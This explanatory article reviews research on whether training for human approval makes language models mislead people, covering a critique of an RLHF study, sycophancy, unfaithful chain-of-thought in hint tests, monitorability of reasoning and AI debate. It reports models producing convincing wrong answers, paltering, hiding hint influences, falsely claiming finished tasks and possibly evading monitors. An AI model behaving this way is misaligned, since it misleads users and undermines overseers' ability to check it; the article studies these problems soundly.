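When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

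### Could the reward recognise a right answer?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage. The models could therefore score how good an argument sounded, but not whether it was true.

During training, the model saw only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that about 86% to 89% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and to justify that choice.

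They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. They tested this setup with only the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup.

The older model or the order of answer and explanation must have contributed to the original result, although Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. This test doesn't show that the arguments had become harmless, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

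In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup, saying that shortening text is common in popular training software and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check long documents. But their paper mentioned neither feature and described the behaviour as emerging from standard practices.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The original experiment still shows that a reward that doesn't depend on correctness can produce persuasive errors, as the approval formula predicts when *r* equals *w*. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their improved model was in the 28% of cases where it was wrong.

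They also criticize the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model to see in full, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if flaws like this explained most of the effect. The more obvious limitation is that many wrong programs can pass two easy tests.

The three-minute limit also matters, because passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, more than most people could read in that time. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits or evaluators with different levels of skill. Raters with more time would probably catch more errors, and under the approval formula, this better discernment would also strengthen a model's incentive to be accurate.

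### Later work on training for approval

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared a model before and after RLHF, but measured its language. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to nearly 10% for weasel words. These results concern what the model wrote, so they don't show how many readers it would mislead.

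The timing of the rating may matter. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings that people or models gave after seeing a simulation of what happened next. Training on these hindsight ratings produced a model that was more useful to people, although they would like the model trained on immediate ratings more at first. This makes sense because someone who learns that a recommended product lacks a feature they needed can better judge the recommendation.

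*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preferences in the training data can make a model agree with users more. When a model repeats a user's mistake and gives reasons for it, the user may take the answer as independent confirmation.

Developers still train models on human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that paid workers help improve its models by choosing between answers, among other tasks. It also reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. Neither finding shows whether the model's remaining errors are harder for people to catch. Nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' before-and-after evaluation with human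 evaluators on a current model.

### Does the stated reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which would help people spot a bad answer if the reasoning were faithful. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions it.

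In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the hint was the user's opinion, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

The final answer people read may be less faithful than the reasoning the model wrote before it. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer could easily miss that their own suggestion had produced it.

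These percentages depend on the scoring method. Young cites a comparison in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. According to several of Anthropic's system cards, its recent models rarely use the hints, which left the company without a reliable test of faithfulness.

Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an informal report on 30 models, disputes this. Every model followed some wrong hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. When models followed a hint, they were also more likely to say so if the hint was wrong than if it was right, with a median gap of 34 points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the models sometimes got right without a hint. This is encouraging, because readers most need to know about a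 hint when it is wrong. But many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the test can't establish whether their full reasoning is faithful.

Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well its own monitoring could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, compared with previous models, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told them to try.

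A model's explanation can omit influences on its answer even when researchers did not plant them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

An incomplete explanation can still help people understand the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes counting an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar test and found that explanations made human participants more accurate and more confident in their predictions. However, someone can predict a model's answer perfectly without knowing whether that answer is right.

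### Two models arguing before a human judge

Debate is a proposed remedy that doesn't require faithful explanations. Two models argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the early experiments. Michael and colleagues (2023) had the single adviser argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result. They also found that, with debate, more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Their judges couldn't read the whole story, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were real. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task had no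 such check.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease.

| Judges | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |

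Debate's advantage was ten points overall (*p* < 0.01) and 15 points among people with mainstream views, so it must have been smaller among sceptics. People's confidence also tracked their accuracy better after debate, whereas a single adviser tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of debate, because a real adviser normally tries to be right. Suppose people follow a single adviser 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the adviser is right in half the cases, they score 60%, about the same as in the experiment. If it is right in 90% of cases and people follow it at the same rates, they score 76%, which is better than the 70% that people achieved with debate. At these rates, debate gives better results only if the adviser is right less than about 75% of the time.

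Researchers sometimes use AI models as cheap substitutes for human judges, but the models may respond differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used instructions to give AI judges correct or incorrect beliefs beforehand. Debate raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points among judges with correct beliefs and lowered it by 5 to 9 points among those with incorrect beliefs. Their final accuracy was no better with debate than with a single adviser.

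The medical-student model of Khanna and colleagues, in which a good explanation gives an answer extra weight, suggests why a second explanation might help people. If each side of a debate has an equally polished argument, the two weights cancel:

odds after debate = odds before × (weight of the true side ÷ weight of the false side)

A person who starts with a 50% belief in the right answer would drop to 40% after hearing an argument with a weight of 1.5 for the wrong one. An argument of equal weight for the right answer would bring them back to 50%. They would end up above 50% only if the argument for the right answer were more convincing. With a weight of 2 for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one, their belief in the right answer would rise to 57%.

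The true side may have that advantage when its opponent's claim is easy to disprove. In a debate about a story, for example, it can quote a line that contradicts the other side. It doesn't have that advantage when both sides cite facts the judge can't check. This happened in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, where showing people both sides made them doubt good advice as well as bad. Debate also fails when both proposed answers are wrong, unless the judge can reject both.

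Training models to win debates has the same problem as training them on human approval, because the judge's decision becomes the reward. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to expose errors, but this helps only if the judge can recognise a valid objection. Otherwise, a debater with a convincing wrong answer will win as often as one with the correct answer.
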